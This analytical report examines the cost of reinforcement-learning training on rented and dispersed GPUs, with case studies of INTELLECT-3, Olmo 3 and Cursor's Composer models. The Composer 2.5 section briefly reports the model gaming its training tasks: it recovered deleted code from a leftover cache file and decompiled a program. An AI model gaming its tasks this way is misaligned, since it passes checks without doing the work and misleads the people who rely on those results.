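The billing unit determines who pays for the time GPUs spend waiting. A provider that charges by the token bears that cost and has to cover it in its price, while a customer billed by the GPU-hour pays for every idle minute, including those caused by a badly designed task. Prime Intellect's change from shared adapters to GPU-hours therefore moved some of the risk to its customers, but it also let them train the whole model.

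Neither arrangement requires the customer to buy hardware. Prime Intellect gathers GPUs from many cloud companies, so those companies and their lenders probably bear much of the capital risk. A customer with a dedicated cluster takes on some of that risk, because it pays for the cluster even between runs. Prime Intellect also lets customers who have reserved GPUs rent out the ones they aren't using and reclaim them later.

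The services also save engineering work, which can matter more to a small team than the price of a GPU-hour. There is some competition among providers. Fireworks, which Cursor has used for training, offers RL and also runs the finished model. Modal, another cloud company, has a server that accepts training programs written for Tinker, so a customer could switch providers without starting again.

Customers of closed models are more exposed to a service shutting down than developers who start from an open-weight model, since those developers can take the weights elsewhere if a host closes. OpenAI is winding down the service that lets customers adapt its models, and even active customers cannot start new training jobs after 6 January 2027.

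Hosted training also has to compete with ready-made models that keep getting cheaper. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) notes that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions during the year. From late August to late November, Ornn's B200 price rose by 48%, while its measure of Anthropic's token prices fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million tokens. A firm deciding whether to train a specialised model therefore faced higher training costs and a cheaper alternative. Training could still be worthwhile if the firm used the model heavily enough, as Ramp does, but it would take more use to recover the cost.

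### Whether scattered GPUs are spare and cheap

Dispersed RL saves money when it can use GPUs that few other people want, but there were hardly any of these in early 2026. When SemiAnalysis asked cloud companies for 64 H100s or H200s, half of the companies were sold out. Customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s at Amazon, and some renters had begun to divide up their clusters and sublet them.

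Large laboratories were part of the reason small developers had trouble renting GPUs during the shortage. These laboratories normally sign for four or five years and take tens of thousands of GPUs at once, which should leave shorter contracts to everybody else. During the shortage they also took shorter contracts, and they renewed their existing contracts for H100s and H200s. Small developers had expected those older chips to return to the market at a discount as Blackwell arrived.

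Even poorly connected capacity can attract a large laboratory. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble linking that data centre to its others because of network delays and mismatched chips. Anthropic still rented it for $1.25 billion a month. Dispersed RL is supposed to exploit this kind of capacity, GPUs that cannot join a larger cluster.

By the end of the year the premise had become more plausible. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in November, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had over-committed to. Musk's remark also supports the premise, since dispersed RL benefits when small clusters get cheaper and tightly connected ones get more expensive.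 But SpaceX's cut only brought small customers down to the price that large ones already paid. It removed a scarcity premium but didn't give small customers a discount for using capacity nobody else wanted.

Consumer graphics cards should be better protected from rent increases because large laboratories don't bid for them, but their rents are not reliably low. Song and colleagues' ECHO-2 paper assumes that an RTX 5090 rents for $0.35 an hour, the price on one marketplace in May. Sarı's median hourly rents for November are $0.72 for the RTX 5090, $3.92 for the H100 and $1.94 for the A100.

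At those medians, ECHO-2's saving on the 8-billion-weight model falls from about 34% to 6%, partly because the A100s in the centralised version rent for much less than Google's list price. With the 32-billion-weight model, ECHO-2 becomes 22% more expensive than Prime-RL instead of 4.6% cheaper. A careful renter can pay less than the median, and medians from many companies are not directly comparable with one marketplace's price. The break-even price is a better test. If H100s rent for $3.92 an hour, replacing ten of them with 76 gaming cards saves money if the cards cost less than about $0.52 an hour each. At October's completed-rental price of $2.74 for an H100, the limit is $0.36.

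## INTELLECT-3 and the renting of one large cluster

Prime Intellect is known for pooling scattered GPUs, but it trained its strongest model, INTELLECT-3, on one cluster. The model, released on 26 November 2025, has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token. Its base was GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Renting the GPUs would have cost roughly $1.5 million at the prices of the time. The run therefore shows what a small company can do with free weights and a large rented cluster, without dispersed training.

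### Two months on 512 H200s

According to the technical report, *INTELLECT-3*, all the training took two months on 512 H200s, including some of the experiments.

Before RL, Prime Intellect trained the base model to imitate written answers, in two stages. The first used about 6 million examples, or 217 billion tokens, covering maths, programming, science, tool use and conversation. Much of the reasoning in these examples came from R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. The second stage added about 165,000 examples, mostly of tool use and software repair, and trained the model to handle longer texts.

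INTELLECT-3 therefore benefited from distillation as well as from a free base model. Nvidia and others had already generated the answers and released them. Ornn Data estimated that running open-weight models costs $0.12–0.35 per million tokens. At that price, generating 217 billion tokens would cost $26,000 to $76,000, and probably more with a model as large as R1, but this is still small compared with the other costs.

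RL used 60 machines with eight GPUs each. The learner ran on 16 of the machines, and the other 44 (73%) generated rollouts. Each step used 256 problems with 16 rollouts each, as in INTELLECT-2, and a rollout could run to about 65,000 tokens. The software sorted problems by difficulty as training went on and dropped those the model always solved.

A step took about 1,500 seconds, or 200 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $400 per step, or about 10 cents per rollout.

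Each rollout machine paused in the middle of an answer to load new weights, then carried on writing. Steps would have taken more than twice as long if the machines had finished their answers first. Several versions of the model might therefore contribute to one rollout, and Prime Intellect discarded any rollout that spanned more than eight versions.

Prime Intellect designed part of the system to prevent late failures. The learner and the rollout machines run different software, so they can assign quite different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. Uncorrected, this mismatch could crash a run several days in, and each lost day on 480 GPUs costs $23,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. To prevent this, Prime Intellect ignored tokens on which the two probabilities differed too much.

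INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when RL ended, so more rollouts would probably have improved it. A developer with more money could probably have trained a better model with the same base model and recipe.

### The rental bill

Sixty days on 512 GPUs comes to 737,000 GPU-hours. The table uses two prices per GPU-hour, $2 and $6.53. The first is somewhat above the $1.70 that an H100 cost on a one-year contract in October 2025, and the second is what completed H200 rentals cost in late November 2026.

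| | At $2.00 an hour | At $6.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The whole two months | $1.5 million | $4.8 million |
| 100 steps of RL (42 hours) | $40,000 | $131,000 |
| One rollout | $0.10 | $0.32 |

Prime Intellect may have paid less than either price, since The Cognitive Revolution's *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI* mentions H200s at $1.49 an hour on the company's marketplace.

Renting made the run affordable. Its $1.5 million cost was 7% of the roughly $20 million Prime Intellect had raised by then. If an H200 with its share of a server cost $30,000, half the figure assumed for a B200 in the previous section, buying 512 of them would have cost $15 million, most of what the company had raised.

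The estimate omits several costs:

- Earlier experiments. Weisser, Prime Intellect's chief executive, put the development time at about six months, according to TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect's Intellect-3 proves a 100B-parameter open RL model can match closed-source* (2025), and the cluster accounts for only two of them.
- Salaries. The technical report has 22 authors. If each worked on the model for six months at $200,000 a year, they would have cost $2.2 million, more than the GPUs at the lower price.
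- The machines that ran the model's code. Training used over 4,000 isolated test computers, called sandboxes, at a time. Prime Intellect aimed to fit 256 on a server, so about 16 servers could hold them. The hardware was cheap, but the company had to rebuild the software because a standard design took up to 2.5 seconds per command.
- The task environments, the base model and the answers from R1.

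### Who paid for the environments

Most of the tasks came from work that other groups had released for free. Prime Intellect drew its 21,200 maths problems from four public collections, including one from Open-Reasoner-Zero. It also used 29,300 science questions, 11,600 logic puzzles, 8,600 programming problems and 2,200 web-research questions, the last from a dataset that Z.ai had released.

For software repair, the model worked inside a copy of a real GitHub project and had up to 200 turns to fix a fault before the project's own tests ran. Prime Intellect kept over 20,000 such copies ready. At $200 each, the low end of what Barber and Denain's interviewees paid per task, they would cost $4 million. That overstates their value, because public tools can produce such tasks automatically, but it indicates how quickly the cost of environments could exceed the GPU bill if a developer had to buy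 them.

Free tasks still take work to prepare. A rule-based checker rejected a noticeable share of correct maths answers, so Prime Intellect had a second language model recheck every answer the checker marked wrong. The company also had a small model attempt each problem 8 or 16 times to measure how hard the problem was.

Prime Intellect paid outsiders to build more environments for the Environments Hub, a public library it had opened in August 2025. Its *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) lists payments of $100–500 per environment for beginners and $1,000 to more than $5,000 for experienced builders. The company committed hundreds of thousands of dollars to these grants. One environment can contain thousands of tasks, so these prices are far below commercial ones. They are low partly because many bounties are for rebuilding published tests, and partly because students and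 researchers contribute for reasons other than money. Contributors added over 400 environments in the first two months, about 80 of them reviewed implementations. By 2026 the library had more than 2,500, according to Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence*.

Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) warns that open models will fall further behind if good environments stay expensive and closed. The company profits when people train on its platform, but the worry is reasonable. A public library of environments lowers the cost for everyone, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which can also buy private environments.

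Realistic environments also cost money every time they run. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, named the cost of the simulator as a frequent bottleneck. He recommends building only what a task needs. A customer-service agent can practise on a small mock database of the records it might ask about. Deciding what to leave out takes skilled labour, which cheaper GPUs do not reduce.

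### How much Prime Intellect added

Z.ai had trained its own finished model, GLM-4.5-Air, from the same free base weights, so comparing it with INTELLECT-3 shows what each company's later training added. Prime Intellect ran the same tests on both models and on GLM-4.6, a newer Z.ai model more than three times as large.

| Test | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Difference | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
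| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 84.6 | 90.8 | +6.2 | 92.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 82.0 | 88.0 | +6.0 | 90.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 61.5 | 69.3 | +7.8 | 73.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3 | 74.4 | +1.1 | 78.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 13.3 | 14.6 | +1.3 | 13.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 73.9 | 81.9 | +8.0 | 83.1 |

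These gains are much larger than INTELLECT-2's, and less likely to be noise, since the AIME scores average 32 attempts per question. But part of them may come from how Prime Intellect graded answers. For AIME, a program looked for the final answer in a particular format, and no language model rechecked the answers it marked wrong. INTELLECT-3 was trained for weeks with similar graders, while GLM-4.5-Air may have lost marks for correct answers in the wrong format.

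In its own tests, Z.ai measured higher scores for GLM-4.5-Air, 89.4% on AIME 2024 and 81.4% on MMLU-Pro, which reduce INTELLECT-3's lead to 1.4 and 0.5 points. Read cautiously, the results suggest that Prime Intellect, a small company, at least matched Z.ai's later training in these subjects. That is still impressive for $1.5 million of GPU time, although Prime Intellect also had R1's answers to learn from.

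INTELLECT-3 was well behind the best closed models available when it was released. Prime Intellect's table doesn't include any of them, but Google had released Gemini 3 Pro eight days earlier and reported scores of 91.9% on GPQA-Diamond and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam. INTELLECT-3 was even weaker as an agent. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured its score at 9.1% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks. In competition maths, however, it comfortably beat o1, the leading closed model of a year earlier.

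Frontier models have since improved. Microsoft AI (2026) reported in June that its MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 87.7% on LiveCodeBench v6. The programming scores are hard to compare exactly because Artificial Analysis gave INTELLECT-3 77.7% on LiveCodeBench, 8 points more than Prime Intellect did. On AIME, though, the error rate fell from 12% to 3% in seven months, and Microsoft was not the leading developer. AIME scores this close to the maximum also understate the progress, most of which has been in long agentic tasks.

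### Why Prime Intellect used one cluster

Prime Intellect originally planned to gather surplus computing power from around the world and train models across separate clusters. Rowe (2024) reported in *Fortune* that it had raised $5.5 million for a platform to do this. In February 2025 the company said that training a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents had proved that globally distributed training could be as efficient as centralised training.

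Neither the technical report nor the release announcement gives a reason for the change. The design of the run suggests several.

The supervised stages needed a cluster anyway, because all 512 GPUs worked together on each update, over links of 400 gigabits per second. Since that cluster was already leased, it was the obvious choice for generating rollouts too.

Sending weights was also much easier inside the cluster. At 16 bits per parameter, INTELLECT-3 takes up 212 gigabytes. Sending a full copy would take 28 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second link, which is longer than a training step, and almost five hours at ECHO-2's 100 megabits per second. Sending only the changed weights would probably have cut both times to minutes or less, but Ruan and colleagues did not publish measurements of this method until 2026.

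Few volunteers could have taken part in INTELLECT-3. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3.1* (2025), the model card for an updated version of the same size, recommends two H200s to run the model. The weights alone would fill seven RTX 5090 gaming cards. The four RTX 3090s that were enough to contribute to INTELLECT-2 hold less than half of the weights.

Prime Intellect could still have scattered the rollout machines. Each of the 44 ran as an independent server, and adding machines raised output in proportion. Nebius, a cloud company that supplies Prime Intellect, says the software generates rollouts on every available cluster and collects them for central training. But scattering would have saved little. Even if RL had taken up the whole bill, the 5% saving measured for a 32-billion-parameter model would have been about $74,000, and a few days of trouble with unreliable machines could have used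 that up.

Prime Intellect kept INTELLECT-2's practice of training on slightly stale rollouts. In its release announcement, *INTELLECT-3*, the company says it concluded from the earlier model that RL should always work this way. On a single cluster, the main benefit is that the learner doesn't have to wait for an agent's longest attempts to finish.

Prime Intellect also had a commercial reason to rent one large cluster. It trained INTELLECT-3 on the software it sells, so the model was also a demonstration for customers. In the Sequoia interview, the company's co-founder Johannes Hagemann said that some large companies have nobody who can debug a GPU cluster. Such companies are more likely to pay for a working cluster than for a network of strangers' graphics cards.

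For still larger models, even generating rollouts works best on a tightly connected cluster. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* describes training GLM-5, a Z.ai model with about 800 billion parameters. Like INTELLECT-3, GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of weights, called experts. To get the most output, Prime Intellect recommends spreading the experts over 32 or more GPUs, which must then exchange data at every layer for every token. It also records which experts each token used and sends this record to the learner, traffic that alone can reach tens of gigabits per second. Machines generating rollouts this way depend on one another, unlike those in ECHO-2, which mostly worked independently.

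Renting time on such a cluster is surprisingly cheap. Prime Intellect trained GLM-5 on software tasks with 224 H200s, at under five minutes per step. Even at $6.53 per GPU-hour, each step costs at most $122, so 1,000 steps would cost up to $122,000 and take up to three and a half days. Each step used only 256 rollouts, a sixteenth as many as for INTELLECT-3, and the total excludes the cost of the environments and all failed attempts. But a small firm could afford it if it found someone willing to lease it 224 closely linked GPUs for a few days.

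### Olmo 3, with nothing borrowed for the base

Ai2, an American non-profit institute, pre-trained its own base model for Olmo 3, a family of models released in November 2025. Ai2 publishes the training data as well as the weights, so outsiders can check what a model was trained on before RL. The costs are also unusually clear.

According to *Olmo 3*, a summary of Ai2's report, training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Pre-training took about 47 of those days, and everything after it took about nine. At the implied price of $2 per GPU-hour, the base model cost $2.3 million, and the supervised stages and RL together cost at most $440,000. A developer who downloaded Ai2's base model would therefore have avoided five sixths of the total cost.

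Ai2 then continued the RL for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result in December as Olmo 3.1. The extension used about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Olmo 3.1 scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, 10 points below INTELLECT-3, though the two developers tested under different conditions. Prime Intellect probably spent about half as much on GPUs as Ai2 and got a model that was better at maths, largely because Z.ai had paid to train a larger base model.

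Final training runs used a small share of Ai2's computing. *A full accounting of models GPU use*, a summary of a study of the GPU-hours behind Ai2's models, attributes 3.8% of those hours to RL, 30.9% to pre-training and 36.9% to generating synthetic data. Of the hours not spent on synthetic data, 82.2% went to experiments and 17.8% to final training. If the same ratio applied to the $2.75 million run, training and experiments would have cost about $15 million. Z.ai bore most of the equivalent costs for INTELLECT-3.

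Ai2 could afford this because others provided the capital. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded it $152 million in 2025 for open AI infrastructure, and Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that the first Blackwell systems entered service in May.

### After INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect soon followed with INTELLECT-3.1, the same model with more RL on maths, programming, software repair and other agentic tasks. Its model card gives no scores, so it is hard to tell how much the extra training helped. By early June 2026 Prime Intellect had not announced an INTELLECT-4, and most of its posts that year were about tools for customers' models.

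Those tools sell well. When Prime Intellect announced its $130 million round in July, it reported over $100 million in annualised revenue and more than 6,000 customers. Nvidia and Dell, which profit from sales of AI hardware, invested through their venture arms. According to Sacra, GPU rental is one of Prime Intellect's main sources of revenue, so a good part of that revenue presumably goes to the cloud companies that own the machines.

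The new capital is modest by the standards of the largest developers. The full $130 million would rent about 2,300 H200s for a year at $6.53 an hour each. Anthropic's expiring H200 lease covered more than twenty times as many.

Prime Intellect has also begun to work on pre-training, a cost it avoided with INTELLECT-3. In the interview that TBPN Digest summarises, Weisser said that few Western companies still offered everything from pre-training to RL, and that governments and large firms did not want to depend on Chinese open-weight models or closed American ones. His company was therefore helping Arcee AI, an American start-up, to pre-train open-weight base models, and 2,000 H100s were being prepared for a much larger one. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting those GPUs for a month costs $2.9 million, about twice the total rental cost of INTELLECT-3.

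## Composer 2 and Cursor's move to SpaceX

Cursor makes software in which an AI agent writes and edits code for programmers. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model trained from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, with rollouts running in the United States and Europe. On Cursor's own test, the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. This result is the best evidence so far that open weights and dispersed RL can help an outsider reach the frontier in one field. But in April Cursor said it was "bottlenecked by compute" and turned to SpaceX, which completed a $60 billion purchase of the company in August.

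### Two stages of training on a free model

Cursor compared three free base models from Chinese companies. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Kimi K2.5 answered 83.2% of a set of questions about programming libraries, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5 (79.2%) and DeepSeek V3.2 (68.9%). DeepSeek's model was better at tracking a file through many edits and at predicting Cursor's private code. Cursor still preferred Kimi K2.5, partly because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

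The first stage was continued pre-training, in which Cursor trained Moonshot's model further on next-word prediction, using a large amount of text, mostly code. Federico Cassano, who led the research, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the amount was almost on the scale of ordinary pre-training.

Cursor had tested the idea on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. It gave copies of the model three different amounts of continued pre-training, then trained each with the same RL. The copies that predicted code better also earned higher rewards. Continued pre-training therefore makes later rollouts more productive, but it needs closely linked GPUs, so dispersal does not make it cheaper.

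In the second stage, RL, each rollout was a whole working session. The model received a request, read files, ran commands and edited code, perhaps over 50 turns, before a grader scored the result. Cursor compared the rollouts within each group, as GRPO does, but did not divide by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 rollouts in a group solve the task, but eight score 1.00 and eight score 0.99 because of untidy comments, the standard formula gives the tidy ones +1 and the untidy ones −1, as if eight had solved the task and eight had failed. Without the division, the values are +0.005 and −0.005, so the model learns little from the trivial difference.

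Composer 2 can take in 200,000 tokens at once, and long sessions exceed that, so during RL the model learned to summarise its own work and continue from the summary. Cassano said that Cursor extended rollouts to millions of tokens this way. Summarising also avoids most of the extra memory that very long rollouts would otherwise need.

Cursor bought no task environments. Cassano pointed out that GitHub has a huge supply of real software projects, and that a model can install whatever each project needs to run. Running the projects was the expensive part, because every session had its own virtual machine with a full development environment. Cassano described asking for 100,000 of these machines at once. Cursor also kept a second copy of its product's servers so the model could practise with the real tools. It already had much of this equipment, because the same platform runs the cloud agents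 it sells to customers. A firm without such a product would have to build or rent a platform.

### One learner and several rollout clusters

The run used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four, with the CPUs hosting the virtual machines. The learner stayed in one cluster. For the rollouts, Cursor rented machines in the US and Europe through Fireworks. It also used GPUs that served its previous model, Composer 1.5, at hours when few customers were using them. By the definitions used so far, the run was distributed but not decentralised, because Cursor controlled all of it.

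Sending weights was the obvious obstacle, since a full copy of the model takes up about a terabyte and the learner produced a new version every 5 to 15 minutes. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* describes the same solution as Ruan and colleagues' system, which is to send only the differences between versions. In its example, the average difference was about 20 gigabytes, or 2% of the full model. Cursor says the compressed differences in its own run were "a handful of gigabytes".

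The learner uploaded each difference to ordinary cloud storage, so the rollout clusters did not need a direct connection to the learner. Each cluster downloaded the difference and rebuilt the exact new weights. Over a link of one gigabit per second, 20 gigabytes take about three minutes and a full terabyte takes nearly two and a half hours. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks said an update usually took less than a minute and never more than a few, and the rollout machines stopped for about 30 seconds to load it.

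This largely resolves the doubt about bigger models that remained after ECHO-2, since the transfer is practical even at a trillion parameters if each site has a good connection. ECHO-2's workers had connections of 100 megabits per second, at which 20 gigabytes would take about half an hour to transfer, twice as long as Cursor's slowest training step.

Staleness was manageable too, because each update took 5 to 15 minutes, so a ten-minute session would span only one or two. The rollout machines also switched to newer weights partway through a session, as in INTELLECT-3's training.

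The machines were very different from those of INTELLECT-2's contributors. Even at four bits per parameter, the model takes up 520 gigabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of sixteen RTX 5090 gaming cards. Fireworks could use smaller groups of GPUs than the learner needed, and in principle older GPUs, but these were still professionally managed data-centre machines.

### What scattering saved

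Cursor dispersed the rollouts mainly because it couldn't find one cluster big enough for both them and the learner. Cassano said that very large single clusters were hard to find, and Dzhulgakov added that one twice the size of the cluster they had would have been much harder to find. Moving the rollouts elsewhere left that whole cluster for the learner.

Dzhulgakov, who sells the service, also argued that the arrangement was cheaper because rollout machines don't need expensive networking. Neither company has published a comparison with a centralised run, and Cursor has not published the cost of its run.

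A remark by Cassano weakens the case for large savings. He called it a "myth" that RL uses far more computing for rollouts than for training, and blamed the impression on inefficient open-source software. He reasoned that generating a token takes one forward pass through the model, while learning from it takes the equivalent of three. With perfectly efficient software, the rollout machines would need only a third as many GPUs as the learner, or a quarter of the total.

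In the illustration at the start, rollouts made up 73% of the combined cost of rollouts and learner, so making them 30% cheaper saved 22%. If they make up 25%, the same discount saves 7.5%. Real systems fall somewhere in between. Dzhulgakov gave the conventional share for rollouts as two thirds. Discarding many rollouts, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-2, raises that share because the developer has to generate more of them for each one the learner uses. But better software lowers it, which reduces the saving from dispersing rollouts.

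The gain in access also shrinks as rollouts need a smaller share of the GPUs. If they need two thirds, moving them out of the main cluster lets a developer do a run three times as large as the cluster could support alone. If they need a quarter, the run can be only a third larger.

Renting chips was essential for Cursor, but the scale was far beyond most small developers. Cassano said that Cursor had "tens of thousands of GPUs, not millions". At the spring price of $4.08 an hour, 10,000 Blackwell chips would have cost $29 million a month to rent. This is not an estimate for Composer 2, because it covers only part of Cursor's capacity and some of that capacity served customers, but it is about twenty times the rental bill for all of INTELLECT-3. The technical report names 54 people, compared with 22 for INTELLECT-3.

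### How close Composer 2 came to the frontier

CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' working sessions. SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench are public tests of software repair and command-line work, respectively. The table gives the scores Cursor reported, with the model developers' own figures in brackets where they differ.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
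|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 scored 25.3 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, 14.4 higher on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. Compared with Moonshot's own figures for Kimi K2.5, the gains are smaller, at 10.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual.

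Most of the differences between the bracketed and unbracketed scores come from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Cursor trained Composer 2 in its own harness and tested most of the other models there too, although they had learned to work with different tools. For Opus on Terminal-Bench, it used published results from Anthropic's harness. GPT-5.4 led Composer 2 on Terminal-Bench by 4.8 points in Cursor's test and by 13.4 using OpenAI's figure. Cursor's score for GPT-5.4 is also lower because OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks, which Cursor counted as failures.

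Public tests leak into training data, which is a good reason to use a private one. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a related test, after finding that models could reproduce some solutions from memory. CursorBench is also closer to real work. Its typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on the public SWE-bench tests, and the request is much shorter and vaguer.

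But outsiders can't check CursorBench, and Cursor used it throughout training to guide development. It measures what Cursor wanted, which Cassano described as software engineering "inside Cursor only". That is the right measure for Cursor's customers, but the public tests are better evidence of whether the company reached the frontier in programming generally. On those tests, Composer 2 scored near the leading models of March 2026 but mostly behind them.

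Cursor also looked at whether RL had merely made the model more reliable. It tracked the average score and the best result out of several attempts, and both rose throughout RL. Yue and colleagues had found that RL tends to raise the average but lower the best result. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush suggests that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. The result would be weaker evidence of this if the number of attempts was small, because RL could then raise the best result just by making rare solutions more common. If Rush is right, the finding favours rivals with more GPUs, who can pay for more RL.

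### Composer 2.5 and the shrinking share of the base model

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. It started from Kimi K2.5 again, but with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. Software generates these tasks instead of people. In one kind, described in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the result. These tasks still need supervision, because the model once worked out what the deleted code had looked like from a leftover cache file, and in another case decompiled a program to recover the missing part.

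The company also changed how the model learned from long sessions. A single score at the end of hundreds of thousands of tokens gives little indication of which step went wrong. When the model made a mistake such as calling a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a hint at that point and recorded how the hint changed the model's predictions. It then trained the model to make the improved predictions without the hint.

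Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, 6.1 points more than Composer 2, and 63.2% on a newer version of CursorBench. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* rated it level with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The SWE-bench Multilingual gain is the stronger evidence of progress because that test is public. It also put Composer 2.5 above the 73.0% that Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* was more sceptical, objecting that the main test was Cursor's own and that Cursor had credited Moonshot for the base of Composer 2 only after public pressure.

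Composer 2.5 cost customers $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the $5 and $25 that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Cassano attributed the low price to specialisation, since a model that only has to do one job can be smaller.

Cursor also disclosed that 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into the training it added to Kimi K2.5. Doolpa's *xAI to Supply Tens of Thousands of GPUs to Cursor* (2026), a weaker, second-hand source, puts the share for Composer 2 at roughly three quarters. The share for DeepSeek's R1, measured in GPU-hours, was very different.

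| Model | Share used for the base model | Share added afterwards | Added compute as a multiple of the base model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 5% | About 0.05 |
| Composer 2 | About 25% | About 75% | About 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 85% | 5.7 |

Starting from free weights would have avoided 95% of the computing needed to repeat R1's training in 2025, but it avoided 15% for Cursor's Composer 2.5. A free base model removes less of the capital barrier as developers spend more on later training. Free weights still saved Cursor a great deal of time, along with the skill and data needed for pre-training. Cassano said Cursor started with RL and worked backwards because building everything from the beginning would have taken too long.

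### From tenant to subsidiary

In April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, which had recently merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Cursor had released its first Composer model less than six months before. Composer 1.5 had used over 20 times as much RL as the first, Composer 2 had added continued pre-training, and each increase in compute had produced a better model. Cursor said it wanted to increase training compute much further but lacked the GPUs, and would use SpaceX's Colossus data centres.

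Under the agreement, SpaceX could either buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the work the two companies did together, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026).

By the time Cursor released Composer 2.5, it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, using ten times the total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's total, the shares above imply that the new model would use about 67 times the compute of Kimi K2.5's base. Starting from a base of that size would then have saved only 1.5% of the total. Cursor's own training compute would have risen about twelvefold.

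SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor and paid in shares. *SpaceX’ surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition* (Lazarus, 2026) points out that a few hours' rise in SpaceX's share price covered the cost. The day after the announcement, *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (智东西, 2026) reported that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, had told a company conference that the new model had 1.5 trillion parameters, had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs and was for general use as well as programming.

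Grok 4.5, released three weeks later, was probably that model. xAI says that it trained on "tens of thousands" of Nvidia's GB300s, a lower figure than Truell's. The scores were good but didn't lead the field:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Anthropic's Fable | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 78.9 | 83.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 64.7 | 80.4 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.0, each developer's harness | 62.0 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 64.3 |
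| DeepSWE 1.1, one neutral harness | 53 | 70 | 59 | 67 |

The last two rows show how much a harness can affect scores. On DeepSWE, another test of software engineering, the three rival models scored higher on the newer version with the neutral harness, while Grok 4.5 lost 9 points. The versions of the test differ, so the harness may not fully explain these changes. They are still a reason to discount scores that developers obtain with their own tools, including Composer 2's on CursorBench.

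CursorBench was not useful for judging Grok 4.5. Cursor disclosed that the model's training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on tasks drawn from that code.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor took effect on 14 August (Advisor Perspectives, *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition*, 2026). In its announcement that day, Cursor (2026) said it would now have access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs. The two companies have since trained Grok 4.7 together, on a larger base model than its predecessor's. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that SpaceX renamed Cursor's product Grok Build at the end of November but kept the harness that had made it popular.

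### Could Cursor have stayed independent?

On a favourable reading, Cursor, a young company, came close to the leading laboratories in one field without owning a large data centre or pre-training a model from scratch. The sale doesn't undo that result. After Grok 4.5 came out, Cursor kept offering Composer 2.5 and said it would release more models of that size, so it evidently still saw a use for a cheap specialist model.

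On a less favourable reading, Cursor could reach the frontier but not stay there alone. The best evidence is the statement it made about compute a month after Composer 2, when it was already running rollouts across continents. Dispersal had eased the compute shortage for rollouts but could not ease it for the learner or for pre-training, both of which Cursor wanted to enlarge next.

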